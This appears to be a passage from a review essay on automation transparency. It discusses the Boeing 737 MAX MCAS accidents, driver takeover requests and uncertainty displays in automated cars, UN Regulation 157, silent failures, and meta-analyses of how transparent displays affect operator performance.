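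The investigators disagree about how much the crew's performance mattered. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reports that the Ethiopian investigation found the probable cause to be MCAS's repeated nose-down inputs, caused by the false reading. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2022) published its own comments after EAIB left them out of the final report. It later objected that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance (NTSB, 2023). Both views fit the flight data, since the crew diagnosed the problem correctly but did not reduce thrust or trim enough.

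### Why MCAS was missing from the manual

Boeing originally considered a light to show pilots that MCAS had failed. Skraaning and colleagues describe how Boeing later combined this light with the failure indicator for the speed trim system and treated MCAS as part of that system. Boeing warned in meeting minutes that emphasising MCAS as a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact". It then emailed the FAA asking to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual and training material, and the FAA agreed.

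Boeing had a commercial reason to do this, because airlines would save money if pilots of older 737s needed little new training. It also argued that this was safe because MCAS should rarely activate in airline service and, if it malfunctioned, pilots could use the existing runaway stabiliser procedure without knowing the cause. The first Lion Air crew did that. But the stabiliser stopped whenever the pilot trimmed and started again five seconds later, so it did not look much like a runaway, which is easier to recognise when the motor runs continuously.

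Jamieson, Skraaning and Joe call the accidents a "catastrophic failure of automation transparency" in *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*. They had argued in their earlier report that MCAS was a seeing-through design, meaning that pilots were not supposed to notice it. When the vane failed, the pilots had to counteract a function they could not understand.

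### How much hiding MCAS mattered

Hiding MCAS was only one of several causes of the Lion Air JT 610 crash. In the Indonesian news report *Benang kusut penyebab jatuhnya Lion Air JT 610*, published by Antara, KNKT's chairman names nine linked factors and says that preventing any one might have prevented the crash.

Relying on a single vane was probably the most important design mistake. Both aircraft had a second, working vane, and a simple comparison of the two readings would have kept MCAS off on all three flights. The crews would still have faced a shaking column and conflicting airspeeds, but they could have controlled the aircraft normally. No display could have offered as much protection, because a display helps only if the pilots read it correctly under pressure.

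MCAS also had too much authority. During development, Boeing raised the maximum it could move the stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and nothing limited the number of activations. A single small movement would have been only a nuisance, even to pilots who didn't know its cause.

Competing alerts made diagnosis harder. On the Lion Air flight, the stick shaker warned that the aircraft was about to stall while other instruments showed a fairly level attitude and a high speed. The Ethiopian Airlines crew also had warnings about icing, sinking and excessive speed. An "MCAS active" light might have helped, but it could have gone unnoticed among the other alerts.

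Maintenance helps explain the Lion Air crash, though not the Ethiopian one. The engineer in Denpasar should have checked the vane's readings after installing it, but kept no record of them and gave investigators photographs of a different aircraft. When the NTSB and Boeing later tried the same check on a vane they had deliberately misaligned by 33 degrees, the check detected the misalignment.

Hiding MCAS may have done the most harm between the two Lion Air flights. The first captain reported that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed and that a warning light for the column's artificial feel had come on. He did not mention the stick shaker, the automatic trim or the use of the cutout switches. KNKT attributes these omissions to his incomplete understanding of how the problems were connected. Engineers in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure lines and cleaned an electrical connector, neither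 of which could fix the angle-of-attack vane. KNKT concluded that the missing alert about disagreeing vanes would have led them to a check that exposed the fault.

Calling MCAS part of the speed trim system also made it less conspicuous to the FAA. Closer scrutiny might have led the agency to question why MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack vane and could push the nose down repeatedly. Transparency towards regulators and engineers could therefore have prevented the accidents, even if transparency towards pilots would have made little difference in the few minutes they had.

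### When hiding automation is defensible

Electronic stability control is a hidden function that corrects skids in cars by braking individual wheels to bring the car back towards the direction the driver is steering. Skraaning and colleagues left open which functions designers can safely hide, and comparing stability control with MCAS suggests an answer.

| Condition for hiding | Electronic stability control | Original MCAS |
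|---|---|---|
| The operator has no useful decision to make in normal use | Met: it reacts faster than a driver could | Largely met |
| One false reading is unlikely to trigger it | Met: it compares steering, wheel speeds and the car's rotation | Not met: it used one vane |
| A false activation does limited harm | Largely met: braking is brief | Not met: pushes accumulated |
| The operator's usual reaction still works | Met: the driver can still steer and brake | Not met: pulling back did not stop the trim |
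| A detected fault turns it off and alerts the operator | Met: a dashboard light comes on and the car handles like one without the system | Not met |

The last condition means that even a good hidden function should become visible when it fails. Car stability control, for example, has a warning light, a page in the owner's manual, and fault codes that mechanics can read. MCAS shows why designers should still document a function that they hide from the operator's attention.

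Designers can misjudge whether a function meets these conditions, as Boeing did. Skraaning and colleagues recommend validating such decisions in realistic tests with people. For a function like MCAS, this would mean simulating a false sensor reading and all the alerts it causes, then observing how pilots who have not been warned respond.

### Changes to the aircraft and the law

The redesign mainly changed MCAS itself. In its 2019 response to the Lion Air report, Boeing said that MCAS would turn on only if both vanes agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would never push harder than pilots could counter with the control column. If the vanes disagree, MCAS now stays off for the rest of the flight and a light alerts the pilots. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after requiring a working alert for disagreeing vanes, revised procedures and simulator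 training that included MCAS.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act the following month. Manufacturers of large airliners must now give the FAA details of any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command, including how it can fail. The manuals must also describe any such system, including functions like MCAS, and explain what pilots should do if it malfunctions.

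The act also set a two-year deadline, after which the FAA could not certify new airliners without a crew alerting system that helps pilots prioritise warnings. Congress lifted this deadline for the remaining MAX models in December 2022. In return, it required Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Boeing also had to retrofit both to MAX aircraft already in service.

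## Handing control back to a driver

Drivers get much less training than airline pilots, and they may have only a few seconds to respond when automation can no longer cope. How much a display can help depends on what the driver was doing beforehand and on whether the car detects the problem.

Driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control, requires the driver to watch the road at all times. A display can show the driver how close the system is to its limits. Conditional automation, which is Level 3 on the car industry's scale, drives by itself and lets the driver read or watch a film. When the driver needs to resume control, it issues a signal called a takeover request. A display can make the driver more alert before the request, and the request can include a reason or an instruction. In a silent failure, the automation makes a mistake without detecting it, so it issues no request. Most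 displays do not help in this case because they show only what the automation has detected.

### The limits of adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a set speed on an open road and a set gap behind a slower vehicle, but it can brake only gently. *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible* (Seppelt and Lee, 2006) simulated a version that used at most a third of the car's braking power. With that much braking, a car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 140 metres to stop, while a driver who brakes hard on a dry road needs about 50.

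Owners may not know their system's limits. When the US road safety agency, NHTSA, studied early users of adaptive cruise control, only two participants understood that their own car's system did not detect stopped vehicles.

Seppelt and Lee designed an ecological display for adaptive cruise control (ACC), in which a yellow shape on a dashboard screen shows the car's position and motion relative to the vehicle ahead. The shape moves down as the gap shrinks, gets taller as a collision gets closer and widens as the driver closes in faster. It is a triangle, like a give-way sign, while the driver is catching up, and becomes a trapezoid when the vehicle ahead pulls away. Dashed lines mark the limit of ACC's braking power, so the driver can watch the shape approach it.

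They tested it in a simulator with 24 people, some of whom had no display. The participants also answered spoken questions about restaurants as they drove. In heavy traffic, the vehicle ahead repeatedly braked harder than ACC could. Drivers without the display had five collisions, while those with it had none and braked sooner and more often. In the rain drives, drivers with the display answered the questions in 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 for those without it, so reading the display does not seem to have overloaded them.

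The collision result is striking but may be unreliable, because the statistical test treats the five collisions as independent. That assumption is wrong if one driver had several of them. The display did not significantly change the overall proportion of safe and unsafe interventions, but more drivers with the display switched ACC off in traffic before the hardest braking began.

Some of the benefit may have come from a better view of the vehicle ahead rather than from seeing the automation's limits. The display also made following distance more consistent when participants controlled their own speed. Trapsilawati's side view of air traffic may likewise have helped partly by showing the traffic better.

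In rain, the display made no significant difference to how drivers responded to failures. The simulated radar sometimes lost the vehicle ahead, and ACC then accelerated towards its set speed. The yellow shape faded as the rain got heavier and froze whenever the radar lost contact. Seppelt and Lee think the fading made the freezing harder to see. A frozen shape also looks much like a steady gap, which is misleading when the car is speeding up. But the test was weak, because participants mostly drove without ACC in the rain and braked in response to only 46 failures.

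Each ACC drive contained up to 44 failures in 20 minutes, far more than on a real road. Seppelt and Lee argue that they may therefore have underestimated the display's benefit, since drivers whose ACC rarely fails pay less attention and need a display more. This is plausible only if those drivers still look at the display. Bainbridge doubted that they would, and this experiment could not test it.

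It also compared the display with no display, whereas a manufacturer would more likely choose between a display and a warning sound. Seppelt and Lee (2019), in *Keeping the driver in the loop*, made that comparison with 48 drivers. Those who had continuous information about ACC's state relative to its limits relied on ACC more appropriately, stepped in before failures more often and understood the system better than those who had only warnings. In a second experiment, a display that combined pictures and sound worked better than either alone.

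Drivers can also predict some automation failures by looking at the road. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, both of which require constant supervision. Users described switching the automation off because they expected it to fail, for example in bad weather or on roads with unusual markings. A display of the automation's limits should be most useful for limits that drivers cannot judge from the road, such as how hard the car can brake.

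### Showing uncertainty before a request

A driver who is reading has stopped following the traffic, and a takeover request may come too late for them to understand the situation before they have to act. If the car shows that its confidence level is falling, the driver can look up earlier.

In 2013, Helldin and colleagues tested a display of seven bars on the instrument panel, each representing a level of uncertainty. *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) reports that drivers with the bars spent longer looking away from the road and doing other tasks than those without, yet took over faster. A good display should have this effect, because it lets drivers relax when the automation is working well and save their attention for when it is not.

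Kunze and colleagues used an animated heartbeat on the instrument panel instead of bars. It beat 50 times a minute in clear weather and up to 140 in thick fog, which interferes with the car's sensors. The screen flashed red for half a second whenever the rate rose. The 34 participants searched for targets on a tablet while the car drove itself along a motorway for 20 minutes. Only some had the heartbeat display, but all received one takeover request, by sound and on screen, seven seconds before a collision.

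Participants who saw the heartbeat display took over more safely and had better situation awareness beforehand. Their trust matched the car's changing ability more closely, and eye tracking suggested that they adjusted where they looked according to the level of uncertainty. This is good evidence that a display can help with recovery itself, because the takeover request alerted every driver at the same moment. However, each driver took over only once, and everyone could see the fog, which may be a much better warning than most sources of uncertainty.

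But the heartbeat also significantly increased workload and made participants worse at the tablet task, whereas Helldin's drivers had been able to spend more time on other things. The experiments differ in too many ways to show why, though a number and a moving picture may take more watching than a row of bars. If so, drivers who find the display tiring could switch it off, or stop using the automation, since its main attraction is that it frees their attention.

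Both displays also work only if the driver looks at them. In a doctoral thesis, Kunze points out that drivers who are busy with something else will probably miss changes in such a display. Adding sound could help. In *Using Human–Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Driving*, Shull, Gaspar and colleagues found that three-stage feedback about the automation's confidence may improve takeovers when it combines sound and pictures, compared with pictures alone or no feedback.

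Uncertainty displays have not always helped. In another user study of handovers, drivers performed worse and had a worse experience when the car expressed uncertainty about its abilities.

### How much time the driver has

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, towards a stationary queue. The request comes T seconds before the car would hit the queue. The car keeps its speed v until the driver responds and then slows at a constant rate a. It needs v²/2a metres to stop, so the driver must brake within:

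latest response time = T − v/2a

Hard braking on a dry road slows a car at about 8 m/s². With a five-second warning, a driver travelling at 27.8 m/s (100 km/h) has to start braking within 5 − 27.8/16 = 3.3 seconds to stop in time. The table shows how hard drivers would have to brake after different response times.

| Response time | Distance covered before braking | Braking needed, 5 s warning | Braking needed, 7 s warning |
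|---|---|---|---|
| 1.54 s | 43 m | 4.0 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| 2.45 s | 68 m | 5.4 m/s² | 3.1 m/s² |
| 4.00 s | 111 m | 13.9 m/s² (impossible) | 4.6 m/s² |

The two shorter response times are averages from *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023). With a seven-second warning, even a driver who takes four seconds to respond can stop without braking especially hard. An extra two seconds of warning therefore helps more than any likely improvement in the wording of a request. A display that prompts the driver to look up before the request has a similar effect, because it lets them start preparing sooner.

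Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues point out that, for a driver, recovery also includes looking back at the road and moving hands and feet to the controls. A driver can respond quickly but badly, for example by grabbing the wheel within a second and swerving into an occupied lane. Experimenters often record only when the driver resumed control, so they learn little about what the driver did next.

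### What the request should say

The simplest request is a sound or the words "take over". Designers can add the reason, such as a lane closure, or the action needed, such as braking. The driver has to understand this extra information within the few seconds available, so it needs to save more time than it takes up or prevent more mistakes than it causes.

Giving drivers the reason along with a message has not made them take over faster. Taylor and colleagues used a small talking robot in a driving simulator to test two ways of explaining events to 30 participants. On the first drive, the robot said what was happening or what to do and immediately added why. On the second, it gave the reason only if the driver asked for more information. Takeover times were almost the same on both drives (p = 0.91).

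This result is hard to interpret because everyone had the full explanation on the first drive, when they had less practice. Practice could have made them faster on the second drive and hidden a benefit of the explanation. Drivers seldom asked for reasons when they had the choice, and nine of the 30 never did.

Accuracy mattered more than the amount of explanation. For half the participants, one in three pieces of information about an event was wrong. They took 2.45 seconds to take over, compared with 1.54 seconds for those who always got accurate information. At 100 km/h, a car travels 25 metres in the extra 0.91 seconds. Taylor and colleagues suggest that drivers with the unreliable robot took time to check its information against the road. That would be sensible, but inaccurate explanations can then use up time the driver needs for braking.

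Full explanations may also have made drivers too confident in the unreliable robot. When that robot volunteered its reasons, drivers reached a higher top speed after taking over (90 km/h on average, against 85 when it did not), though average speed and steering did not differ significantly. When the robot gave reasons only on request, participants complied with fewer takeover requests if it was unreliable, but when it gave full explanations, its reliability made no difference. Taylor and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations encouraged too much trust. But participants declined only nine requests in the whole experiment, too few to support a strong conclusion.

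Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, also found no significant benefit from telling drivers why they had to take over. Their simulated car, travelling at 100 km/h, gave five seconds' warning with either "Please takeover" or "Ramp ahead, please takeover", and the 27 drivers whose data they analysed responded about equally fast to either message. The shorter message came when nothing was ahead and the longer one came before a motorway exit, so the study did not isolate the effect of the wording.

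The system can also explain a takeover request after the driver has dealt with the situation. In a 2018 simulator study by Körber, Prasch and Bengler, drivers who received explanations afterwards felt they understood the system better but did not trust it significantly more. Explaining afterwards takes up no time during the takeover, but it can help only with later requests.

Telling drivers what to do has more support. In *The influence of a color themed HMI on trust and take-over performance* (2023), el Jouhri, el Sharkawy and colleagues had 45 people play Angry Birds on a phone while a simulated car drove itself. All of them heard a sound when they had to take over. For two of the three groups, the car also lit up its interior in red or blue and displayed a brake pedal with the word "Brake". These participants reacted faster than those who had only the sound, and the choice of colour made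 no significant difference. The experimenters added the lights and the instruction together, so the lights alone may have caused the improvement. Every request also called for braking, so participants did not need the display to choose between actions.

Eriksson and colleagues made drivers choose between braking and changing lane. They laid graphics over the driver's view of the road, including an arrow for the recommended action and a coloured "carpet". Neither made drivers react significantly faster to the request to take over, but both helped them choose correctly. An experiment that recorded only response time would not have shown this benefit. Helping drivers choose may be the main benefit of a more informative request, because a sound is enough to make them look up but does not help them decide what to do.

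An instruction can go wrong if something interrupts the driver. Psychologists have found that people who prepare for one task and then have to do another can be slower to return to the first, particularly if the original cue was very clear. In *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026) asked whether an informative takeover request might therefore work less well than a vague one if a phone call came just after it.

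Their 45 participants watched videos from a driver's viewpoint and pressed buttons to change speed or lane. An informative cue indicated which change to prepare for, while an uninformative cue indicated only that a change was coming. In half the trials, participants first had to decide whether a string of letters was a real word, a task that stood in for the phone call.

Berger and colleagues measured how quickly people pressed buttons after a cue and then a second signal that told them exactly what to do. Participants responded in 585 milliseconds after an informative cue and 628 after an uninformative one. An interruption reduced the advantage from 50 milliseconds to 37, so it is no reason to prefer vague requests. Errors stayed at around 1% either way. The overall benefit of 43 milliseconds is tiny, though, as a car at 100 km/h travels only about 1.2 metres in that time. A real driver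 who has to work out the right action from the traffic might gain more from an informative cue, or might lose time checking whether it is right.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping systems, which can drive a car on motorway-type roads without constant supervision. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

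The regulation requires the car to show whether the system is active or unavailable, and to display a visual signal if a failure affects the system. A takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, must include a picture of hands and a steering wheel and combine the visual signal with sound or vibration. Within four seconds, the request must become more insistent and, unless the car is stationary, include vibration or another signal the driver can feel. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a manoeuvre to reduce the risk, such as slowing to a stop, but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request starts.

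The car may add text when it asks the driver to take over, but it does not have to explain why it is handing over control or show uncertainty beforehand. The evidence gives regulators little reason to require explanations during the request. The case for displaying uncertainty is stronger, but regulators would need better evidence about the workload and about which designs work before requiring it.

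The ten-second wait also affects how well laboratory results apply to these cars. Kunze's drivers had seven seconds and Wan's had five. Faster responses matter less when the car can keep driving safely for ten seconds than when an obstacle appears suddenly and the car may not be able to wait that long.

### Failures the car does not detect

The regulation also requires the system to check itself for failures, but a self-check can miss a mistake. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that fails to detect one edge of its lane and follows another road marking instead.

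The car measures its position from the wrong line and steers to stay the right distance from it. If the paint is clear, the system's confidence value may be high. Its display then shows a car in the middle of its lane, with low uncertainty and no warning, while the real car drifts towards the edge of the road. The confidence value, the picture and the decision not to issue a takeover request all depend on the same misread line. A more detailed display would only make the mistake more convincing, as with the stuck sensor at the water tank.

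Mole and colleagues studied how well drivers catch such failures without help from a display. In a simulator, participants supervised a car in a bend for 15 seconds at a time. Partway through, the researchers added a constant error to the steering, so the car drifted off line at rates ranging from barely noticeable to dangerous. Participants pulled a paddle behind the steering wheel to take over. In some trials, they also listened for target letters and counted them.

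The researchers measured the safety margin, which is how many seconds remained before the car would have left the lane when the driver took over. On average, for drivers without the listening task:

safety margin = 0.33 + 0.36 × time from failure to leaving the lane

If the car would leave the lane 4.7 seconds after the failure, the average driver takes 2.7 seconds to respond and so takes over with 2.0 seconds to spare. Each additional second before the car would leave the lane adds only about 0.36 seconds to this margin, because gentler drifts are harder to notice and drivers respond to them more slowly.

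The listening task made drivers start correcting later, which reduced the margin by about a tenth of a second. It also made them turn the wheel about 12% less than they would have with the same margin and no task. Response time alone would not have revealed this weaker steering. Drivers still left the road only nine times, in 0.25% of trials.

The average margin understates the risk. In Mole and colleagues' statistical model, the margin typically varied by about 30% of its average, mostly between responses by the same person. Choosing or training better drivers would therefore leave much of the problem in place. When the researchers applied the model to plausible failures on the road, it predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes.

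These drivers were also unusually well placed to notice a failure. They were watching the road, knew their job was to keep the car in its lane, and encountered a steering error in every 15-second trial. A driver who has not seen a failure for months would probably do worse, and one who is reading a newspaper might not respond at all.

A display could help with a silent failure if it let the driver compare what the car has detected with the actual road. If the windscreen showed the detected lane edges over the road, a driver could see that one of them was in the wrong place. If the display showed all detected vehicles, a driver who checked it against the traffic would see that a truck was missing. The missing storm symbol in the Recommender's graph is a similar cue, but the driver has seconds to make the comparison instead of a minute.

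The car could also make the comparison itself, using a second source such as a detailed map or another type of sensor. If the sources disagreed, the car could issue a takeover request, alerting the driver to a failure that would otherwise be silent. Conditional automation needs this kind of check more than driver assistance does, because it allows drivers to stop watching the road, and they cannot make the comparison when they are not watching.

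## How large the benefit is and what it depends on

Experiments on transparency have produced large gains, small losses and many results close to zero. Three main reviews combine these results and reach different conclusions about how much a transparent display typically helps.

### What the reviews found

Van de Merwe and colleagues accepted only peer-reviewed experiments in English, published between January 2000 and January 2021, that compared degrees of transparency in a safety-critical task. Each also had to measure situation awareness, workload or performance. Of 1,575 papers, 17 qualified. Some gave too few statistics for the reviewers to calculate an average effect, so they recorded only whether each measure improved, got worse or stayed the same. An experiment with 10 participants therefore counts as much as one with 176, and "no effect" may mean only that the experiment was too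 small to detect one.

The trend in performance was positive for people who responded to an automated agent's proposals and for people who supervised automation and could step in. It was unclear for people who only watched, because only one of the six studies of this group measured performance.

Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, did calculate average effects. Wickens and two other colleagues summarise the results in *Transparent systems, opaque results*. Transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. It also improved situation awareness and made people depend more on the automation. Researchers often express such effects as Cohen's d:

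d = (average with transparency − average without) / standard deviation

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Rajabiyazdi (2023) was more sceptical in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, accepting only randomised controlled trials. Rajabiyazdi found 46 eligible experiments and sorted them by how many types of information the transparent display added. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* describes one of the resulting analyses, which pooled ten studies. Rajabiyazdi could not conclude from them that transparency improves task performance on average.

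### Why the averages disagree

Ten studies can fail to show a benefit that exists if the benefit varies a lot between displays. Suppose the true benefit averages 0.3 across all displays, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and every experiment compares two groups of 20 people. An analyst who pools ten experiments and finds an average of 0.3 will have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.07 to 0.67. That interval includes zero, so the analyst cannot conclude that transparency helps. With 81 experiments, the number that Rajabiyazdi attributes to Sargent and colleagues, the interval narrows to between 0.17 and 0.43, and the analyst can conclude that transparency helps.

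A designer wants to know how a single new display will affect performance. In this example, 95% of new displays would have true effects between roughly −0.7 and 1.3, and about a quarter would make performance worse. Pooling more experiments hardly narrows that range, because the displays' true effects differ.

The number of studies is probably not the whole explanation, because an average effect of 0.8 would have stood out clearly even with ten studies like these. Sargent and colleagues also used a broader definition of transparency, which included confidence ratings, instructions about the algorithm and displays of raw data, such as Trapsilawati's side view of air traffic.

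The size of the benefit also depends on which outcome is measured. The table shows effect sizes calculated from the averages and test results that Gegoff and colleagues published for their 2023 Recommender experiment. Positive values favour the high-transparency display.

| Outcome | Medium display | High display | d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 88% | 94% | 0.68 | 0.39 to 0.97 |
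| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 s | 13.5 s | 0.81 | 0.51 to 1.10 |
| Workload, out of 100 | 57.6 | 53.0 | 0.31 | 0.03 to 0.60 |
| Correct rejection rate | No significant difference | No significant difference | Within 0.15 of zero | At most 0.43 from zero |

The benefit in this experiment is fairly large if performance is measured by the hit rate, but almost zero if it is measured by the correct rejection rate.

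None of the three reviews establishes how much transparency helps when the automation is wrong. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that three of the studies with proposals found more correct rejections as well as more correct acceptances, but they could not average the gains. Rajabiyazdi divided the ten studies by the participants' tasks and skills, not by whether the automation was right. Sargent and colleagues included responses to automation failures, but the large effect in the summary is for accuracy in general. The average across six Recommender experiments separates responses to correct and incorrect advice, and shows a gain only in accepting correct advice.

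Greater dependence alone can raise overall accuracy. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, and a transparent display makes people 5 percentage points more likely to accept its advice, whether that advice is right or wrong. If there are only two options, correct decisions rise by 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4 percentage points, even though people catch fewer of the aid's errors. Sargent and colleagues found that both accuracy and dependence increased, so greater dependence could explain some of the accuracy gain.

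The averages may also be too high. Researchers are more likely to publish studies of displays that worked, and Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked for this bias or assessed the quality of the studies. A modest average benefit for accuracy and speed still seems likely, but an operator's task, time and ability may matter more than the average.

### Workload and the form of the display

A transparent display adds information to read, but it can also save the operator from working that information out. Whether workload rises depends on which effect is larger. Only two of the studies in van de Merwe and colleagues' review found an increase in workload.

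In one study, participants supervised a small robot on a track, and it sent them longer text messages in the more transparent condition. Their workload scores rose in that condition, mainly on the questions about physical effort. The experimenters thought participants had counted the extra reading as physical work. In the other study, participants monitored a robotic member of an infantry squad, and their eyes rested longer on the display when it had more symbols. That could mean the display was harder to read, or that participants were using what it showed.

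Graphics may take less time and effort to use than text because people can compare shapes and positions without reading a sentence and holding it in memory. At four words a second, a 20-word explanation takes five seconds to read, before the operator has compared it with anything. An operator can see that a bar is too short in much less time. Gegoff and colleagues think their graphics lowered workload as well as speeding up decisions.

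The explanation is plausible but poorly tested, because most experiments that use text differ from those that use graphics in their tasks and content too. Rajabiyazdi's experiment came closer to a direct comparison. In it, 24 chemical engineering students used a machine-learning aid that diagnosed parts of a hydraulic system, such as a valve or pump. They saw the rules that led to the diagnosis, a graph of how much each measurement had influenced it, or both. Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that showing the aid's reasoning improved the students' performance, workload, trust or decisions to rely on the aid. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage for one format.

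Graphics also save effort only if they simplify a comparison the operator needs to make. A bar graph helps a Recommender user because the task is to compare two vehicles. A bar graph of a controller's internal settings might give the water tank operator more to look at without showing anything the operator needs to compare.

### Time pressure and competing tasks

Even an efficient display takes time to use. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send. The shorter limit made decisions less accurate and increased workload. High transparency improved accuracy overall but did not reduce the harm from time pressure.

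The transparent display still seems the better choice under a short deadline, but it does not make up for the lost time. In the same group's experiment with confidence labels, participants who had 25 seconds to decide took about 11 on average. A 12-second limit would leave many such decisions unaffected but cut off the slow ones. The slow decisions may include cases where someone has spotted a mistake and is still working out whether it matters. If so, time pressure would be particularly bad for catching wrong advice.

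Other tasks compete for the operator's attention in a similar way. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 24 qualified US Army aviators who did four tasks at once on a screen. Software estimated each pilot's workload and adjusted how much of the work the automation did. In two of the four sessions, a display showed what the automation was doing and why. The researchers also varied whether pilots chose to hand over a task or the system forced them to.

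Vogl and colleagues expected the transparent display to reduce pilots' workload, but it caused a large increase (p = 0.002). Pilots also multitasked less efficiently and were worse at monitoring the simulated systems. They understood and anticipated the situation better with the opaque display. Transparency did not significantly increase trust, but letting pilots choose when to hand over a task did. The researchers recommend opaque displays by default, with transparency available on demand or in selected phases of flight.

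This is a serious counterexample, because the participants were professionals and their task was closer to real cockpit work than a series of isolated decisions would be. But the explanations mostly covered why the automation had taken over a task, which a busy pilot may not need to know at the time. The experiment measured workload, awareness and trust, but not whether pilots caught the automation's mistakes. Explanations that only add work during normal operation could still help when something goes wrong.

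Transparency on demand also requires operators to know when they need it, and Recommender users who could choose the fuller display left it closed on most missions. A designer could instead have the display open automatically in certain situations, such as when two sensors disagree, and stay closed otherwise.

### Complex situations

Explanations might be most useful when a situation is too complicated to understand at a glance, but operators also have the least attention to spare in those situations. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues examined this in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024). They asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret the display of an autonomous system that steers a ship clear of other vessels and shallow water. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The display had four versions,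 which differed in how much information they gave about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload. Complex traffic reduced awareness and increased workload, and transparency generally did not prevent this. It did, however, keep complex traffic from reducing the navigators' understanding of the system's reasoning.

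Despite this gain, navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display also showed its reasoning. A few extra seconds matter little on a ship with ten minutes before a possible collision, but they are too much of a delay for a driver who has five seconds to take over. The researchers advise caution about using the same approach where time is short.

The results are good evidence that professionals can absorb a fairly detailed display, but weaker evidence about failure detection, because the navigators' task was to interpret what the system showed them. Seeing a system's reasoning should make it easier to answer questions about that reasoning. To catch a mistake, the navigators would also have to notice that the reasoning did not fit the traffic outside.

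### Attention control

Some people also benefit more than others from the same display. In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), participants chose uncrewed vehicles using automated advice that came with no, medium or high transparency. Those with better attention control, the ability to stay focused on what matters for a task and ignore distractions, used the automation more accurately when it was more transparent. Those with poorer attention control did not benefit.

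An average can hide a split like this. If half of a group gains 10 percentage points in accuracy and the other half gains nothing, the average gain is 5 points, which matches neither half. Two experiments with the same display could also get different results just because one recruited more people with good attention control.

The finding fits the results on time pressure and multitasking, where people also seem to benefit less when they have less attention to give the display. It does not prove that attention control is the cause, because researchers cannot assign attention control at random, and people who score well on it may also be more motivated or better at arithmetic.

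Employers could select operators with better attention control or train operators to improve it. Simplifying the display may be safer, because even an operator who scores well on attention control can be tired at the end of a night shift. If people with poor attention control don't benefit because they can't take everything in, a display that shows one clear discrepancy should help them more than one that gives a full explanation.

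### Students and professionals

Most of what researchers know about transparency comes from people who had never used the automation before the experiment. Twelve of the 17 studies in van de Merwe and colleagues' review used students or other non-experts. Only four used people with relevant experience, and in two of those four the participants were ordinary drivers. Gegoff and colleagues' participants watched two 20-minute training videos and finished the experiment in two and a half hours.

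Experience could increase or reduce the benefit of explanations. Experts know what a sensible answer looks like, so an explanation gives them more chances to notice something odd. But they may already know most of what it contains, and then it mainly takes up space. Professionals who have seen an aid succeed thousands of times may also have stopped reading its explanations, a habit that an experiment lasting one afternoon can't reproduce.

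Results from professionals are mixed. Nuclear crews detected more process deviations when displays showed small automatic devices, but fewer in the experiment with an automated start-up. A transparent display improved the navigators' understanding but reduced the Army aviators'. In another study in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, airline pilots checked an automated planner's proposed diversions less when the planner was more transparent. The type of display and the task seem to matter at least as much as the participants' expertise.

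Field evidence is rarer still. In *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018), a researcher sat with railway signallers in four British control centres and coded what they were doing every five seconds for 90 minutes. All 21 signallers had at least five years' experience with Automatic Route Setting (ARS), which sets routes for trains and decides which late train goes first. ARS does not show which route it will set next, so signallers must predict it from experience. They can override ARS by setting a route before it does or by switching it off for a section of track.

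Laboratory studies usually find that trust depends most on how reliable and competent the automation is, but among the signallers it depended most on understanding the automation. Those who intervened least were more likely to say they understood how ARS worked and why it made its decisions, and they also trusted it more.

This difference from the laboratory is not very surprising, because experimenters deliberately vary reliability, whereas the signallers all used much the same dependable system. Reliability therefore had little chance to explain differences between them. The evidence is also thin. Balfe and colleagues compared only about 13 people at a time, on 19 statements and three kinds of activity. They found nine significant results among the 57 comparisons, where about three would be expected by chance. The study also does not show that understanding led to better decisions. The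 researchers did not judge whether each intervention was right, so a signaller who rarely intervened might have understood ARS well or might have missed its mistakes.

The observations are more reassuring about complacency than many laboratory results. After years with reliable automation, the signallers still spent an average of 48% of their time doing nothing but monitoring, though the share ranged from 16% to 73%. Nobody left the workstation for three minutes or more. They seemed to adjust their effort, sitting up to watch closely when they expected to intervene and leaning back when they did not. However, a researcher sat beside them, which may have kept them more alert than usual.

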